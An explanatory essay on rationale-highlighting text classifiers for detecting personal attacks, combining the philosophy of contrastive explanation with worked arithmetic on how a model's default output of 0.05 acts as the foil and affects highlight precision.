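# Default outputs and contrastive explanation: how a model's null hypothesis shapes what its explanations show

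## How a text classifier can show the words behind its decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label or score to a piece of writing. Given the comment "Thanks for the edit, but you are a complete moron", a classifier for personal attacks should output a probability close to 1. Some classifiers also highlight the words behind that output, here perhaps "complete moron". Researchers call the highlighted words a rationale. A moderator can check a rationale quickly, and a person whose comment was removed can learn what was wrong with it.

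*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) suggests that an explanation is information that separates an outcome from some alternative, so explaining why something happened means explaining why the alternative didn't. The paper adds that choosing the alternative explicitly can make a model's explanations more precise, as it did for the highlights of the paper's attack detector. Evaluating these claims requires some knowledge of how the highlighting works.

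### A selector and a predictor

Carton and colleagues started from a model that Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, which made the highlighting part of the classifier itself. Several other methods of the time probed a finished classifier, for instance by fitting a simpler model to its behaviour around one input.

Their model consists of two neural networks. The selector (both papers call it the generator) reads the whole comment and computes, for each word, the probability that it belongs in the rationale. A random draw from those probabilities gives each word a 1 or a 0, and these digits form the mask. The predictor receives only the words marked 1 and produces its output from them. For the comment above, the mask 0000000011 passes on "complete moron" and withholds the other eight words.

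Both were recurrent networks, which take in words one at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. The selector runs over the text in both directions, so its probability for a word depends on the words around it. This context is necessary to distinguish different uses of the same word. The invented examples in the 2018 paper include "jerk" as an insult and "don't jerk me around, thanks", which is not an attack. In that paper's version of the predictor, a masked word leaves the running state unchanged.

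In this arrangement, the predictor never receives the masked words, so they cannot contribute directly to its output. Probing a finished classifier does not give this guarantee. But the selector processes the whole text, so its choice of words can still pass information to the predictor.

### What the training rewards

The training data consist of texts and their labels, with no annotations showing which words to highlight. The two networks learn together. The predictor learns to reduce its error on the rationales it receives, and the selector learns to reduce a loss with three terms.

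cost = (output − label)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₁λ₂ × (breaks)

A break is any point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, and the two lambdas are weights that the researchers choose. The squared prediction error favors selections that let the predictor get the answer right. The word count favors the shorter of two selections that predict equally well. The break count favors whole phrases, since a five-word phrase in mid-sentence has two breaks while five scattered words have ten.

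In the basic version of their model, Carton and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.0006 and λ₂ to 2, so each selected word adds a penalty of 0.0006 and each break adds 0.0012. The penalty for selecting "complete moron" is therefore 0.0024, for two words and one break, since the comment ends there. Extending the selection to "you are a complete moron" adds three words and no breaks, which raises the penalty by 0.0018. Suppose the label is 1. If the longer phrase raises the output from 0.90 to 0.95, the squared error falls by 0.0075, which outweighs the added penalty. If it raises the output only to 0.905, the error falls by about 0.001, which is less than the added penalty. An empty rationale incurs neither penalty, so it matters what the model outputs when it sees no words.

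Neural networks learn through small adjustments that lower the loss, but a mask of 0s and 1s can't be adjusted by small amounts. Lei and colleagues got round this with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that draws a mask, computes its loss, and shifts the selector's probabilities towards masks with low loss. The method works, but its estimates are noisy and training can be slow and unstable.

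The prediction term also rewards any selection from which the predictor can recover the label, including an unwanted private code between the two networks. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show an example in which the selector picked only a full stop from a positive beer review. If the selector picks full stops in positive reviews but not in negative ones, the predictor can recover the label from the punctuation.

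Liu and colleagues admit that they cherry-picked this example, but they also ran a broader test in which a selector picked a tenth of each review without regard to the label. A predictor trained on the selected text reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, though not on new ones. A classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same selected text, so that text contained little sentiment. A rationale can therefore be the true basis of an output and still give a reader almost no information about the review.

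### From a sum to a probability

The predictor's last step turns its final state into a probability. It multiplies each number in that state by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias term. The total, s, can be any number, so the model passes it through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

To get back from a probability to the total behind it, take the natural logarithm of the odds:

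logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 means even odds and a log-odds of 0. A probability of 0.05 means odds of 1 to 19 and a log-odds of −2.94, and a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 and a log-odds of 2.20.

Evidence adds up on this scale but not on the scale of probabilities. If the probability starts at 0.05, adding 2.94 on this scale raises it to 0.50, and adding 2.94 again raises it to 0.95. A third addition of 2.94 raises it only to 0.997, because even strong evidence changes the probability little when it is already near 0 or 1.

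The sum starts at the bias. With a bias of −2.94, the words in the rationale must add 5.14 for the output to reach 0.90. If the mask hides every word and the recurrent part of the network has no constant of its own, the model gives its default output, which the bias alone determines.

### Comparing highlights with human marks

In the 2018 paper's claim, "more precise" is a technical term that compares the model's highlights with words that people marked. Suppose an annotator and a model mark the ten-word comment as follows.

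| | Thanks | for | the | edit | but | you | are | a | complete | moron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Model | ✓ | | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Rationale precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator also marked, here three out of four, or 0.75. Rationale recall is the share of marked words that the model highlighted, three out of five, or 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

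A model that highlighted all ten words would have a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1, which also gives an F1 of 0.67. Looking at precision and recall separately is therefore useful, especially when the claim is about one of them.

Lei and colleagues measured precision on 994 beer reviews in which people had labelled each sentence with the aspects of the beer it covers. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 81% for a model based on attention (learned weights over the words) and 38% for a simpler classifier that used words and word pairs.

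The setting was favorable because Lei and colleagues had selected training reviews in which the ratings for different aspects did not move together. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists a precision of 32% for the same design on reviews without that filter, when it selects a tenth of the text. If beers that look good also tend to smell good, words about smell predict the rating for looks, and nothing in the three-term training objective discourages the selector from using them.

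Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, reject the comparison with human marks. They imagine a model that predicts cancer from the name of the hospital on a radiology report. An annotator would never mark the hospital's name, but highlighting it correctly shows what the model used and warns the reader not to trust the prediction. They prefer to measure how accurately a model predicts when it can use only a fixed share of the text.

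That objection is fair when the question is what a model has learned. It is weaker for insults, because people decide what counts as a personal attack, and a moderator wants to find the offending words. But while a high F1 is evidence of agreement with people, it doesn't prove that the highlights show how the model made its decision.

### Rationale models in 2025 and 2026

The two-network design is now ten years old. Newer rationale models mostly use transformers, networks that represent each word using all the other words at once. They usually start from a transformer, such as Google's BERT, that has already been trained on a large body of text.

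Putting BERT into the 2016 design without other changes makes the rationales worse. On the aroma of beers, Yuan and colleagues found an F1 of 32.0 out of 100 with BERT, against 41.8 with a small recurrent network. They attribute the drop to BERT's many layers, which add context to each word's representation. By the last layer, they argue, the representations are so similar that the selector has trouble distinguishing an informative word from a comma. In their modified version, the first seven of BERT's twelve layers select the rationale, discarding irrelevant words along the way, and the other five predict from the remaining words. This raised F1 on aroma to 64.0.

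Dai and Goebel stay closer to the original, with one BERT as selector and another as predictor. They replace REINFORCE with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and treats the hard choice as a smooth one when computing adjustments, so that ordinary training works. Their training objective penalises selections that are longer or shorter than a target length, but doesn't penalise breaks. On film reviews, this model reached an accuracy of 0.912 using about a tenth of the text, against 0.914 for a BERT classifier given the full text. Smaller versions lost somewhat more accuracy, but regained it when they were trained on the large model's rationales as well as the labels.

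*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) makes a more radical change by using a single transformer to classify the full text and, in the same pass, give every word a value between 0 and 1 for each possible label. Training then blends the low-valued words towards an uninformative filler, feeds the altered text back in, and adjusts the values until the remaining words support the label and the removed words do not. The classifier never learns from altered text. On film reviews, with as many words as the annotators had marked, the model's rationales scored an F1 of 0.54, against 0.51 for a two-network model in the 2016 style, and it also classified better. However, it loses the old guarantee that unselected words had no influence on the prediction, because it predicts from the full text and a word with a low value may still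 have affected the result.

*MIL-BERT* (Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh, 2026) describes a model that selects passages instead of words from very long documents. The model scores overlapping windows, typically of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the main version, the highest-scoring window for each label determines that label's score. The model can handle texts of nearly a million tokens.

Other recent work no longer requires the model to find its rationales unaided. *Less Is Moral* (2026), on detecting moral concerns in text, trains a selector on spans that people marked and penalises differences between neighbouring words, much as Lei and colleagues penalised breaks. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) use a transformer with a sigmoid output and no selector. They derive word scores from its attention weights or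 from other standard measures of importance, and penalise scores that differ from the human marks. With attention weights, the highlights reached an F1 of 0.60 on English social media posts. The penalty applies only to posts that people had labelled as harmful, so the training does not specify which words to highlight in a harmless post.

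## The argument that every "why" asks "why this and not that"

Whether a model should highlight anything in a harmless post depends on what an explanation is. Carton and colleagues take a view of explanation that has a long history in philosophy. Applied to a classifier, it becomes a five-step argument.

1. Someone who asks why a thing happened has an alternative in mind, often without saying so.
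2. A good answer cites something that differs between what happened and the alternative.
3. An explanation is therefore information that distinguishes the two.
4. A person who asks why a classifier gave a certain output is asking this kind of question.
5. So the choice of alternative decides which words belong in the answer.

Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". Most objections to the argument concern whether there is always a foil and whether naming one adds anything to a list of causes.

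### Unspoken alternatives

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen considers why Adam ate the apple. Someone who asks this may want to know why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't give it back, but not why he chose the apple over a pear. Van Fraassen concludes that every why-question contrasts what happened with a set of alternatives, which speakers usually leave unstated because the context makes them obvious. He thinks Bengt Hansson made the point first, in unpublished work from 1974.

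When the context doesn't make the alternative obvious, an answer can address the wrong one. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells an anecdote that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used. A priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." This explains why he robs banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a good life.

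Such examples show that some why-questions are ambiguous until someone supplies a foil, but, as Gijsbers notes, they can't prove that all why-questions are. David Lewis (1986), in *Causal Explanation*, recognised plain why-questions alongside contrastive ones. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, sides with the contrastive view but mentions two dissenters, Van Bouwel and Weber. They think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, but can also ask a plain question out of curiosity about how a fact came about. In their view, the answer to a plain question is an unbroken causal chain.

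Defenders of the contrastive view can reply that the foil of a plain question is that the thing didn't happen. Someone who asks why there is a green flame here, with no other colour or object in mind, would then be asking why there is a green flame rather than no green flame. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben called this rewording "a tedious pleonasm". He has a point, because every statement has a negation, so a foil of the form "not P" is always available and rules nothing out.

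In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton also finds little use for such a foil, although he was sympathetic to the contrastive view. To say what made the difference between Johnson winning a race and not winning it, one has to work out what would have been different beforehand if he had lost. But he could have lost in countless ways, each with a different history. Asking why Johnson won rather than Christie leaves far fewer possibilities.

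Lipton's practical example is a car that belches black smoke. A complete list of the causes would include many that the engine also needs to run normally, and removing one of those might only stop the car from working. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally is much more likely to identify the fault.

The claim that every why-question has an informative foil therefore looks too strong. The argument about classifiers needs only the weaker claim that people who want a usable answer usually have something more specific in mind than "not this". This matters a lot for an attack detector, because "not an attack" looks like a bare negation. It covers a thank-you note, a spelling correction and a furious but permitted reply, and different words separate an attack from each of them. The detector also outputs a probability, so a person can ask why it is 0.90 rather than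 0.05, or rather than 0.50.

### What a good answer cites

In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), Lipton starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But events have many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it.

Lipton's solution, which he called the Difference Condition, was that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) quotes the condition from his 1990 essay.

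His standard example is paresis, a brain disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's infection is still a cause of his paresis, but it doesn't explain the contrast, because Jones's medical history contains a matching event.

Lewis had proposed a simpler test, in which an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. He went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and the invitation from Monash explains this because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton objects that the Monash invitation would still pass the test if Oxford had invited Lewis too, though it would no longer explain his choice. The explanation therefore depends on Oxford not having sent a similar invitation.

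In the paresis case, both men could also have fallen ill, since Smith's disease did nothing to protect Jones. Philosophers call such foils compatible, and they are a problem for accounts in which the fact must rule out the foil. In 1987 Ruben analysed "P rather than Q" as meaning roughly that P happened and that this prevented Q. That fits two runners in a race but not Smith and Jones, and in 1990 he allowed other relations in place of prevention.

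Lipton thinks that when we ask why Smith rather than Jones fell ill, Jones stands in for a Smith who stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that healthy Smith, so we compare the real one with Jones, a similar man, and hold fixed whatever the two have in common. Gijsbers disagrees and treats comparisons between two people as a separate kind of question.

Users of a classifier can ask both kinds of question. A commenter may want to know why the model flagged her comment rather than passing it, or why it flagged hers and not her opponent's. If both comments contain "moron", that word may explain why the model flagged hers at all, but it can't explain why the model treated the two differently.

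Lipton admits that his account works best when there are two real cases to compare, and less well when the foil is what would have happened without some interference, as when a particle swerves in a field instead of flying straight. This is less of a problem for a classifier, because anyone with access to it can create the second case by deleting some words and running it again.

He also has no rule for events that differ from the foil in several ways, some with opposing effects. This gap does affect classifiers, because an attack may differ from an ordinary comment in a dozen words and the Difference Condition doesn't determine how many to highlight. In the two-network design, the penalties on word count and breaks help determine that number.

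### Whether contrast adds anything

Mittelstadt and colleagues report that Ruben doubted that all causal explanations are contrastive, and thought that even if they were, traditional theories of explanation could deal with contrast. On the traditional approach, one answers "why P rather than Q?" by explaining why P happened and then adding something about Q.

Lipton replies that a contrast can be easier to explain than the fact alone. Suppose he went to see the play *Jumpers* last night, when *Candide* was also showing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out. This could not happen if explaining a contrast always included explaining the fact. Gijsbers supports Lipton with the example of a man who keeps sticking a knife into his hand and says that fire would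 hurt more. The man has explained why he isn't using fire, but hardly why he is using a knife.

Christopher Hitchcock found a way to keep the traditional approach. He suggested that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P while taking for granted that one of the two happened. Given that Lipton saw either *Jumpers* or *Candide*, his taste in plays may well be enough to explain why he saw *Jumpers*.

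Gijsbers concludes that little remains to argue about. A contrastive explanation is part of a full explanation, and the foil determines which part. Whether only the part or only the whole should be called an explanation is a question of terminology.

The argument about classifiers is compatible with this settlement. Ruben can keep his traditional theory, and the foil still determines which causes an answer should mention. But then "information that distinguishes an outcome from an alternative" describes only one part of an explanation and is too narrow to define explanation in general.

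Van Fraassen uses probability, which is closer to what a classifier computes, to describe how an answer distinguishes a fact from its rivals. In his account, a good answer shifts probability towards the fact and away from the rivals. Hansson had suggested that the fact need only be more probable than the average alternative once we have the answer. By that standard, taking vitamin C would explain recovery from a cold even if it had no effect, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers. Similarly, a highlighted word in a high-scoring comment doesn't explain the score unless it helped to raise it.

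Van Fraassen therefore compares the probabilities before and after the answer. In his example, there are a thousand possible outcomes, of which ten start with a probability of 0.099 each and the rest have negligible probabilities. After the answer, the outcome that occurred, which is one of the ten, has a probability of 0.090, and every other outcome has just under 0.001. Its probability has fallen slightly, but its odds against each of the other nine have risen from even to about 99 to 1.

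The comparison must start from information that leaves out the fact that the outcome occurred. Otherwise the outcome would already have a probability of 1, and no answer could raise it. Van Fraassen says he can't offer much guidance on what else to leave out, and he treats that choice as also depending on context.

### Asking why a classifier gave its output

Miller applies these ideas to an imagined program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. To explain why the program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning how many eyes or wings it has. But bees also have six legs, so the number of legs doesn't explain why the program labelled the picture "beetle" rather than "bee".

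A computer can record every multiplication that led to a neural network's output, so one common reason for preferring contrastive explanations, that nobody can know the full causal history of an everyday event, doesn't apply here. But such a record would still be a poor answer. Gijsbers borrows an example in which someone sees a colleague fall past a third-floor window, asks why, and is told that he was falling past the fifth floor a second earlier. Together with the laws of motion and the absence of obstacles, that is a sufficient cause, but it leaves the onlooker almost as puzzled as before. A person who asks why their comment scored 0.90 would be similarly puzzled if told that the weighted sum came to 2.20.

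Miller argues that laypeople would find contrastive explanations more intuitive even when the causal chain is short enough to display. But Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish questions about a particular case from questions about how a trained model works in general, and an engineer with a general question may not need a foil.

Even when the output and the foil are fixed, people can want different kinds of reason. Van Fraassen imagines a father who asks his son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. That answer is impudent if the father wanted to know whether they were expecting company, but useful if the two of them are rewiring the house. Van Fraassen therefore defines a why-question by the fact, the set of alternatives, and the kind of reason that counts as relevant.

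Someone who asks why a comment scored 0.90 rather than 0.05 could be asking about the words in the comment, the labels in the training data, or the rules the annotators followed. A rationale consists of words from the comment, so it can only give the first kind of reason. Within that limit, the choice of foil determines which words belong in the answer.

Miller distinguishes a foil from the imagined case people use to test for a cause. The two are easy to confuse because writers call both counterfactuals. To test whether "moron" caused a comment's high score, one imagines the same comment without "moron", which changes the input. A foil is a different output, such as "not an attack". Choosing a comment for comparison also chooses an outcome, because every comment receives a score. Choosing an outcome doesn't determine the comment, however, since countless comments could score 0.05.

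Mittelstadt and colleagues point to a similar choice in methods that measure each input feature's contribution by switching it off. These methods don't specify what the contribution is "compared to". Researchers can set a word count to zero, but if a loan model accepts only applicants with valid salaries, they have to compare one salary with another, and it isn't clear which they should choose.

### One comment and two foils

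Suppose a classifier sorts comments into harmless, insult and threat, and it labels "You moron, I know where you live" a threat. It computes a total for each label, and the difference between two totals is the log-odds between those labels. The invented figures below show how each phrase changes the log-odds of "threat" against each of the other labels.

| | Threat against harmless | Threat against insult |
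|---|---|---|
| Before any words | −3 | −1 |
| "You moron" | +2 | −1 |
| "I know where you live" | +3 | +3 |
| Total | +2 | +1 |

The odds of "threat" against "harmless" are about 7 to 1, and both phrases contribute. Without the insult, the total would be 0 and the two labels would be equally likely. An explanation of why the model chose "threat" rather than "harmless" should therefore highlight both phrases.

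The odds of "threat" against "insult" are about 2.7 to 1. "You moron" lowers these odds because, in this model, it is stronger evidence of an insult than of a threat. An explanation of why the model chose "threat" rather than "insult" should therefore highlight only "I know where you live". The comment, the model and the output are the same in both cases.

A reader who doesn't know the foil can easily misread the highlights. If only "I know where you live" is highlighted, the insult may have had no effect on the model's output, or it may have had an effect without favouring "threat" over the foil.

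Whoever picks the foil also partly controls what the reader learns. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a malicious explainer could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. A platform might explain why it removed a comment rather than leaving it alone, when the commenter wanted to know why it removed the comment rather than attaching a warning. Some methods compute explanations for a chosen alternative outcome, but they help only if the user cares about that alternative.

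### Which alternative people have in mind

If a question doesn't name the foil, whoever answers has to guess it. Miller's survey suggests that the foil is the event the asker expected, because people ask why when something surprises them. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested that idea against two others.

They recruited 200 adults in the United States and gave them 15 very short stories, three versions each of five scenarios. In one version, Sally opens a window, although Frank is the one who wants cooler air and the air conditioning would work better. For each story, participants chose one of three alternatives, such as Sally turning on the air conditioning.

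About 50 people read a question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Three other groups of about the same size never saw the why-question. The first didn't know what Sally did and chose what could happen next. The second learned what she did and chose the alternative closest to it. The third chose what could have happened instead.

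Besch and Gerstenberg compared how often each group chose each of the 45 alternatives. Foil choices correlated at 0.82 with choices of what could have happened instead, 0.62 with closeness, and 0.58 with prior expectation. Prior expectation predicted individual choices less well than assuming that all three options were equally likely.

Their explanation is that the outcome itself is informative. Before Sally acts, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, the reader may infer that she is hot too, or that she wants to do Frank a favour. The most likely alternative is then that Sally would have turned on the air conditioning.

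Judgements of what could happen next had a correlation of 0.86 with judgements of what could have happened instead, so the study doesn't separate the two cleanly. Asking what could have happened instead is also close to asking for a foil outright, which may account for part of the success of those judgements. The study also used only stories about a person's action in a particular situation, and participants couldn't suggest their own foils.

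Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models that newer ones have since replaced, and collected 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 stories. GPT-5.2's matched in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6, and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

The models' choices of foil were also inconsistently related to their other judgements. Judgements of what could have happened instead accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choices of foil, but only 37% in GPT-5.2's, 31% in Llama's, 16% in Mistral's and 3% in Qwen's. None of the three judgements predicted any model's individual choices better than assuming that each foil was equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot why.

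The human results give us reason not to assume that the foil for an attack detector is whatever someone expected before reading the comment. If attacks are rare, a moderator expects an ordinary comment. But after reading "Thanks for the edit, but you are a complete moron", the moderator may instead compare it with a blunt complaint about the edit. The difference between these foils may matter little here, because neither is an attack and "complete moron" distinguishes the comment from both. With many labels, or with no usual outcome, a different foil could change the answer completely.

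A person's prior expectation can still be a reasonable starting point for measuring evidence, even when it is a poor guess at the foil. People can use the outcome to work out which foil a questioner means, but van Fraassen's comparison of probabilities has to start from information that excludes the outcome.

### Why better highlights don't follow

If the argument succeeds, the question of which words explain an output is often incomplete until someone specifies the foil, and different foils can call for different words. This is a claim about what explanations are. The argument doesn't establish Carton and colleagues' further claim about what happens to a neural network's highlights when its designers specify the foil.

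Fixing the foil could fail to help in several ways. The selector may still choose words that go with the label by coincidence, or a private code like the full stop in Liu and colleagues' example. Designers might also fix a foil that the annotators didn't have in mind. The model could then answer the designers' question better but match the human marks less closely, which would lower its measured precision.

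Even for people, a fixed contrast can have drawbacks. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* describes an experiment in which 340 adults could look for several kinds of pattern that predicted an outcome. Committing to one contrast, such as why this person rather than somebody else did something, made participants less likely to discover the other patterns. A designer who fixes a foil could likewise draw attention away from evidence relevant to a different question.

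Researchers therefore need experiments to test whether a fixed foil makes a model's highlights more precise. These experiments require a way to build a foil into the model, which Carton and colleagues did through the output the model gives when its input contains no words.

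## How a model's default output stands in for the alternative

The default output is what the predictor produces when the mask hides every word, so it is the same for every comment. Carton and colleagues write the predictor's output as f(x, z), where x is the comment and z is the mask, so the default output is f(x, 0).

The default can serve as an alternative because the model outputs it unless a highlighted word changes the score. Asking why a comment scored 0.90 then means asking which words moved the score from the default to 0.90.

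### From an empty mask to a number

Suppose the predictor begins with a running state of zeros. Masked words don't change it, so when every word is masked, only the bias term b reaches the sigmoid, and the default output is σ(b).

Random initialisation normally puts b near 0, and σ(0) is 0.5. An untrained predictor that receives no words therefore outputs about 0.5, as if the comment were as likely as not to be an attack. Carton and colleagues argue that the natural value for a comment without any detectable attack is close to 0. No finite bias gives exactly 0, because the log-odds of 0 is minus infinity. They chose 0.05, which requires

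b = logit(0.05) = −2.94

Setting the last layer's bias, b, to −2.94 gives a default of 0.05 only if no other constant in the predictor affects the output when every word is masked. The recurrent unit that Lei and colleagues used, and that Carton and colleagues adopted, has other constants, including one, c, that it adds just before computing the state. They don't affect the default if masked words leave the state at its initial zeros. But if a version of the model fed the unit blank words instead, the state would be tanh(c), and the default would be σ(w·tanh(c) + b), where w is the last layer's weight vector. With b set to −2.94, that default would differ from 0.05 unless w·tanh(c) happened to be zero. The safe way to find a model's default is to run it on a fully masked comment.

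### What the highlighted words add

The statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing needed a way to add up clues when they worked together on codebreaking in the Second World War. Good's *Weight of Evidence* (1985) surveys the concept they used, which closely fits the predictor's last step.

Let H be the hypothesis that a comment is an attack, H′ the hypothesis that it isn't, and E some evidence, such as a word in the comment. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence:

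P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H′ | E) = P(H′) × P(E | H′) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E), and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln [P(H | E) / P(H′ | E)] = ln [P(H) / P(H′)] + ln [P(E | H) / P(E | H′)]

The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the weight of evidence, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

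Good's example is a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with this die as with a fair one, so each six adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that the die is loaded. Any other face is four-fifths as probable, so it subtracts 0.22. Three sixes add 2.08 whatever the starting odds. After seeing them, someone who began at even odds should put the probability that the die is loaded at 0.89, while someone who began at odds of 1 to 19 should put it at 0.30.

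Turing measured such weights in decibans, tenths of a base-10 logarithmic unit. I. J. Good thought one deciban, about 0.23 on the scale used here, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence people can perceive. A default of 0.05 is about 13 decibans below even odds.

The predictor's bias plays the role of the prior log-odds, and the highlighted words contribute the rest of the total. An insult worth +4 raises the total from −2.94 to 1.06, a probability of 0.74. With a bias of 0, the same insult would give a probability of 0.98.

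The difference matters more for a harmless comment. With a bias of −2.94, the model outputs 0.05 without highlighting anything. With a bias of 0, it has to highlight words that contribute −2.94 to reach the same output, and these words must be evidence that the comment is harmless. "Thanks" is a plausible candidate. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2017), which introduced the comments that Carton and colleagues trained on, mentions "thank" as an important feature of its own classifier.

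### How far the comparison with evidence holds

Logistic regression, a simple classifier, can match Good's formula exactly. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the products to a bias. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) show in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* that one can read the bias as the prior log-odds and each product as the weight of evidence from that feature, provided the features don't interact.

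Words do interact, and recurrent networks can take this into account. Good notes that separate weights simply add up when the pieces of evidence are independent of each other under each hypothesis. Two insults in one comment are not independent, because a writer who has used "moron" is more likely to use "idiot" as well. One can still measure what a piece of evidence adds to the rest. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose other records suggest a 10% risk of not repaying. If information about revolving credit raises the risk to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the information has a weight of 0.81. Its weight would be almost zero if the other records already determined it. Similarly, the fifth insult in a comment may add very little to the first four. An individual word therefore has no fixed weight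 in the predictor, but the rationale as a whole does, and that weight is the total minus b.

If the output isn't a probability that the comment is an attack, even that total is only analogous to a weight of evidence. The targets in the examples that Carton and colleagues print are often fractions such as 0.714 or 0.3. Wulczyn and colleagues explain that a model trained on the share of annotators who saw an attack predicts that share. A default of 0.05 then means that about one annotator in twenty would call the comment an attack. The arithmetic is the same, but the number describes disagreement among people as well as uncertainty about the comment.

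The identity also shows that H is still "attack" and H′ is still "not an attack" whether the bias b is 0 or −2.94. A contrastive question about a threat rather than an insult would need a different H′, and changing b doesn't change H′. The prior doesn't affect the weight of evidence either, which depends only on the likelihoods, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) makes explicit. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026), which uses Good's measure to assess other explanations, also takes H′ to be the negation of H, although it allows other choices.

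If an insult adds 4 to the model's score with one bias, it also adds 4 with the other. The bias changes the output the model gives when no words are highlighted, and this affects which words are worth selecting. With a low default, the model can output "not an attack" without highlighting anything, so words that merely confirm that output are unnecessary.

The default output, b, can serve as the foil when the question is why a comment got this score rather than the usual one, but not when the question compares two comments. If a commenter asks why the model flagged her comment and not her opponent's, we can subtract one comment's total from the other's, which cancels b because it is in both. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) derives the same cancellation for a classifier that adds up evidence from separate features.

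*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split between a starting point, or prior, and accumulated evidence to much larger models. It treats examples in a language model's prompt as evidence, and a direct shift in the model's internal activations as a change to the prior.

### Why a low default should improve precision

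The selector's training loss determines when a highlight is worthwhile. With the same penalties of 0.0006 per word and 0.0012 per break, highlighting a single word in the middle of a comment adds 0.0030 to the loss, because the word has a break on either side. The model should select the word only if doing so reduces the squared error by more than 0.0030.

For a comment with a target of 0, an empty rationale has a squared error of 0.25 if the default is 0.5, but only 0.0025 if the default is 0.05. With the lower default, even a perfect prediction could reduce the error by only 0.0025, which is less than the 0.0030 penalty for including the word.

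| | Default of 0.5 | Default of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of an empty rationale, target 0 | 0.2500 | 0.0025 |
| Penalty for one word in mid-text | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Most that the word could save overall | 0.2470 | −0.0005 |

With a default of 0.5, very weak evidence is enough to justify a highlight. A word that moves the log-odds by −0.012 lowers the output to 0.497, which reduces the loss enough to offset the penalty for highlighting it. Lowering the output to 0.05 reduces the loss by 0.2475, enough to offset the penalty for highlighting an unbroken phrase of about 400 words. The objective therefore strongly favors highlighting something in every harmless comment.

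Human annotators looked for attacks, so they should have marked nothing in the harmless comments, and every highlight there lowers precision. Suppose one of ten comments is an attack, and the model highlights five words in it, four of which annotators also marked. If the model highlights nothing else, its precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. If it also highlights one word in each of the nine harmless comments, its precision falls to 4 out of 14, or 0.29. Recall is the same in both cases, so the argument predicts a gain only in precision.

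Highlighting a word is guaranteed not to lower the total loss only if the word is in mid-text and the default is below about 0.055, so a default of 0.05 only just qualifies. The first or last word of a comment has only one break, which reduces the penalty to 0.0018. Highlighting a "Thanks" at the beginning could therefore still lower the total loss if it brought the output from 0.05 to below 0.026, though never by more than 0.0007. Carton and colleagues also tried smaller penalties, down to 0.0003 per word and nothing for breaks. At that setting, superfluous highlights could lower the total loss even with a default of 0.05.

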